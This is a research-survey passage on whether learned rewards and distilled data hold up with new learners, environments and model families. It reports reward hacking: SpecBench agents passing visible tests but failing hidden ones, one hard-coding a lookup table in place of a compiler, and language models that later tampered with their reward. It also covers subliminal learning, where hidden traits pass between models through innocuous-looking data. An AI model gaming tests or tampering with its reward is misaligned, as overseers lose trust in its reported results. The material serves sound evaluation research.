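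Coding agents show how widely learners can share such a failure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests separately covered joining tables and grouping rows, and the hidden tests required both in one query. Models from several developers passed nearly all the visible tests, but every model did worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points across three search strategies. One agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of test inputs instead of a working compiler.

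These agents revised their code against hand-written tests rather than training on a learned signal, so this was not a retraining test. But it does show that very different models can all succeed by exploiting the same weakness in the signal.

### A reward that is right for the wrong reason

A learned reward can match the true one throughout an environment while computing something else. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) built a small grid world where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block that appears in either the top left or bottom right corner. They fitted a reward network to the true reward on an expert's moves.

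The true rule gives a reward of 1 when the agent covers a goal that was visible one step earlier, but the network's output depended almost entirely on the state after the move. Michaud and colleagues suspected that it had learned a simpler rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible and 1 otherwise. The two rules agree in this environment because an agent standing on the only goal hides it from view.

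The researchers confirmed the suspicion with hand-made inputs. When they deleted the goal, the network output nearly 1, although the agent had not reached anything. When they showed two goals with the agent on one of them, it output nearly 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it output a large negative number.

Changing the learner would not have exposed this, because the two rules give almost the same reward for every move in the original environment, so any agent gets almost the same training from either.

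A new environment did not expose the error either. With goals in both corners, PPO agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one. The reward network's values had changed, but they were still higher for standing on a goal (about 0) than for standing elsewhere (slightly below 0). Michaud and colleagues then imagined an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object, and its true return would be 0. So a new environment reveals the error only if it removes the coincidence that the learned reward relies on, and hand-made inputs are a quick way to find that coincidence.

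Finding that a learned reward relies on a cue such as an on-screen score does not show how much harm that reliance will do. In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network relied on the score display, and removing the display made its output much noisier. Yet PPO agents trained on the noisier reward reached 58% of the return of agents trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present. In Breakout, where the network relied mostly on the ball, agents reached 35% without the display and 39% with it.

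### Why a new environment is a separate test

Fu and colleagues used a maze to show that a reward can train agents well until someone moves a wall. Recent theory explains which parts of a reward a single environment leaves undetermined. Suppose a maze has three goals, one of them walled off. An expert's route gives no evidence about the value of the blocked goal, so a learned reward could value it at 0 or at 100. Every competent learner trained in that maze would behave the same way under both values, and the difference would appear only if the wall were removed.

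Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In each environment, some changes to the weights leave the best policy as it was, and demonstrations there can't determine the weights in those directions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the loss of return in a new environment $P$ by

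$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{N} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrations, $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the training environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related measure of how noisy the demonstrations are. $B$ limits the size of the weights. The term $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best policy in $P$ depends on directions that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, and training more learners in the old environments provides no information about the second.

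The tests used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the table shows its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between any two training environments. In the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs were much closer than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
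|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative of ten environments chosen each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, ten environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's actions, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert, so the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies depends on where the demonstrations came from. In a set of 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as rotating through the mazes did with 100. Some of the chosen mazes were unsolvable. They were informative because an expert that wanders at random when every goal is blocked shows that the other squares are all worth the same. These are small problems with exact solutions, and Villin and colleagues leave neural network rewards to future work.

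Demonstrations also can't settle which reward to reuse in a new environment, because many rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour under new dynamics. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select one by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Selecting a different reward could produce a different agent in the new environment, so anyone who publishes a frozen reward should state how they selected it.

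Hao and colleagues also compare two ways to reuse a reward. One estimates the reward in the source environment, freezes it and then solves the new task, so estimation errors pass into the new agent's values. The other estimates the reward and solves the new task together, using observed transitions from the new environment, which removes the main effect of those errors. Experiments in a sepsis simulator agreed with the theory. A retraining test has to freeze the reward, so a failure in a new environment may partly reflect errors that joint estimation would have reduced.

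### Learners stronger than the ones tested

A signal that works with today's learners may fail with stronger ones. The classic evidence comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which used hand-written rewards with known flaws. In one simulation, the policy controls a car joining a motorway. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the flawed one uses average speed. Small policy networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This kept average speed high because the more numerous motorway cars could keep moving fast, but the stopped car made no progress on its commute.

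Five of the nine flawed rewards produced policies that scored well on the written reward but badly on the true one, even though the two rewards could be positively correlated. In four cases, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

Later results are mixed. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, though no model closed the gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models, but even a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a better reward and clean data had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once direct questions showed that a model had learned how its evaluator worked.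 That ability appeared in the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, so changing the family would not have substituted for changing the size. With Raychev and colleagues' Thinking judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak but declined the earliest.

Exploitation may depend on how complex the exploit is compared with the honest solution and on how well the agent can search, an explanation that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) attributes to recent work. A stronger learner finds both the exploit and the honest solution more easily. This would explain why strength helped in *SpecBench*, where the honest solution was the hard part, but hurt on the motorway, where the exploit was harder to find.

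Since the direction is hard to predict, the test should include a learner at least as strong as the strongest one anyone plans to train, and should train it for at least as long. The result does not apply to stronger learners that become available later.

### Choosing a criterion without a true reward

Michaud and colleagues point out that reward learning is useful precisely when nobody can write down the true reward. Outside simulators, experimenters therefore need another criterion for judging the new learner, and that criterion can also be flawed.

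A second reward model is the easiest check to use repeatedly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a common measure of overoptimization, the gap between the score from the reward model used in training and the score from a held-out reference model. The reference can reveal only mistakes it does not share, so it should come from different preference data and a different model lineage. Even then, as Raychev and colleagues say of their Gold ratings, a high score shows quality under a learned reference and is not independent evidence of what people prefer.

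Human judgment is a more direct test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. But new judgments may not be independent. If the raters who labelled the training data also judge the result under the same time pressure, they will approve of the bias they introduced. Different raters with more time and better tools for checking answers provide a stronger test.

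If there is a written specification, hidden tests can come from it instead of from the signal. *SpecBench* does this, and each task includes a reference program that passes both sets of tests, proving that the hidden tests can be passed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* suggests comparing the new policy with one that people already trust. Unusual behaviour is then a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault, because a better policy will also behave differently.

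The criterion for a pass should also cover tasks outside the training set, because tests on the original task alone would not detect gaming that spreads to other tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models that had learned simple ways of gaming their training later became more likely to exploit other evaluators. Some tampered with their reward without any training on that kind of task.

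An experimenter can test the criterion itself by adding a reward with a deliberately planted flaw. If judges rate agents trained on the flawed reward as highly as the others, their approval of the real candidate is weak evidence. Without a true reward, the experimenter also can't train an agent on it to provide a ceiling, so a normalized score would need some other upper limit. The experimenter can still report how often people prefer each new agent to a fixed reference agent.

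### When a failed signal is still usable

A failure on new learner designs doesn't prove that the signal is bad, either. A reward that fails with PPO may be the best choice for someone who will only train SAC agents. The failure does limit where people can use the reward, which matters if they plan to publish it or change algorithms.

A poor score may also mean that learning is slow, for example because the reward model has low variance under the new policy. Michaud and colleagues trained Atari agents for 10 million steps, and with the score displayed, the agents reached only about 40% of the return obtained by training on the true reward. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour or whether it favours the right behaviour but the agents learn it slowly. Training for longer and recording both the predicted and the true return would help to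 distinguish these explanations.

### Traits that pass only between related models

A large transfer gap is usually a bad sign for a reward or an image dataset. In subliminal learning, it suggests that the data contain something specific to one model. Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed any answer that contained anything else. Only students that shared the teacher's base model picked up the preference.

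Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that preferred cats. After training on 25,800 number lists, one Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

A short calculation shows why shared starting weights help. Let $\theta_0$ be the common weights and $f_\theta(x)$ a model's outputs on some inputs $x$. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, to $\theta_0 + \epsilon u$, where $u$ is the direction that reduces the trait's loss fastest. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, the teacher's outputs change by about $\epsilon J u$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a gradient step to match those outputs moves in the direction

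$$v = J^\top(\epsilon J u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \cdot v = \epsilon\,\lVert J u\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

To first order, the student's step can't increase the trait's loss, and it reduces that loss unless $Ju$ is zero. This holds even if $x$ has no connection with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix of derivatives, so the two steps need not point the same way.

The argument covers a student that takes one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. It also applies only if the teacher acquired the trait through training. A teacher that was only prompted has the same weights as the student, so its behaviour needs another explanation.

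Shared weights also aren't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number lists while varying what teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among those students. Chance would rarely put more than about 4% of runs above every control.

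| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models does occur, but it is usually weak. The strongest cases among Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Among OLMo models, sharing starting weights gave no clear advantage when the pretraining data differed.

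The pattern changes when students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer there in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher assigns a probability to the animal's name even when the name never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing transferred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

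Useful skills can transfer in the same hidden way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and that training on those answers improved letter counting in a student from the same base model. In one setup the student reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the base model. A student from another family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting. On a scale where the control scores 0 and direct training scores 1, its normalized score is about 0.003. Because direct training showed that Nemotron could learn the task, this result is much better evidence of model-specific content than a low score alone would be.

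### Competing accounts of the mechanism

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of the transfer from prompted teachers. A prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The vector affects both what a model says about cats and which numbers it picks, but its effect on the numbers is specific to each model. For example, vectors from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

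Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers carry meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections shared by the teacher and student carry much of the signal.

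Hadley and Gultepe found no sign that students of prompted teachers had learned a steering vector, which conflicts with Blank and colleagues' results. Their methods may partly explain the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector derived from questions about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the prompt itself. Tang and colleagues found that the signal's form also varies between models. Random numbers that matched only the teacher's number frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but 5% to 36% in OLMo.

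### Which students to test

Testing only unrelated students could miss a hidden trait, and adding a student from the same base may not catch it either, because the training method also matters. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the student that named the cat 87% of the time was trained with low-rank adaptation, which restricts each weight matrix to a simple change. A student trained on the same data with all its weights free to change named the cat only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists instead of 25,800, both kinds of student acquired the trait strongly.

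The optimizer and learning rate also matter. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain SGD, but Feng and colleagues got transfer with 100,000 distinct lists and a much larger learning rate. An earlier study found that the most restricted students learned the trait poorly. Feng and colleagues traced this to using one learning rate for every student. When they tuned the rate for each student separately, the most restricted students learned the trait best.

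The teacher's exact checkpoint may not be the most sensitive student. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, numbers from one partly trained Pythia model affected later checkpoints more than they affected that model itself. A cautious test would therefore use several checkpoints from the teacher's lineage as students, trained with the methods future users are likely to choose, along with students from other lineages. Each student needs a control trained on data from a version of the teacher without the trait.

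The experimenter must also know what to look for. Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss most of the effect. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in response to everyday requests, such as a request for a short story.
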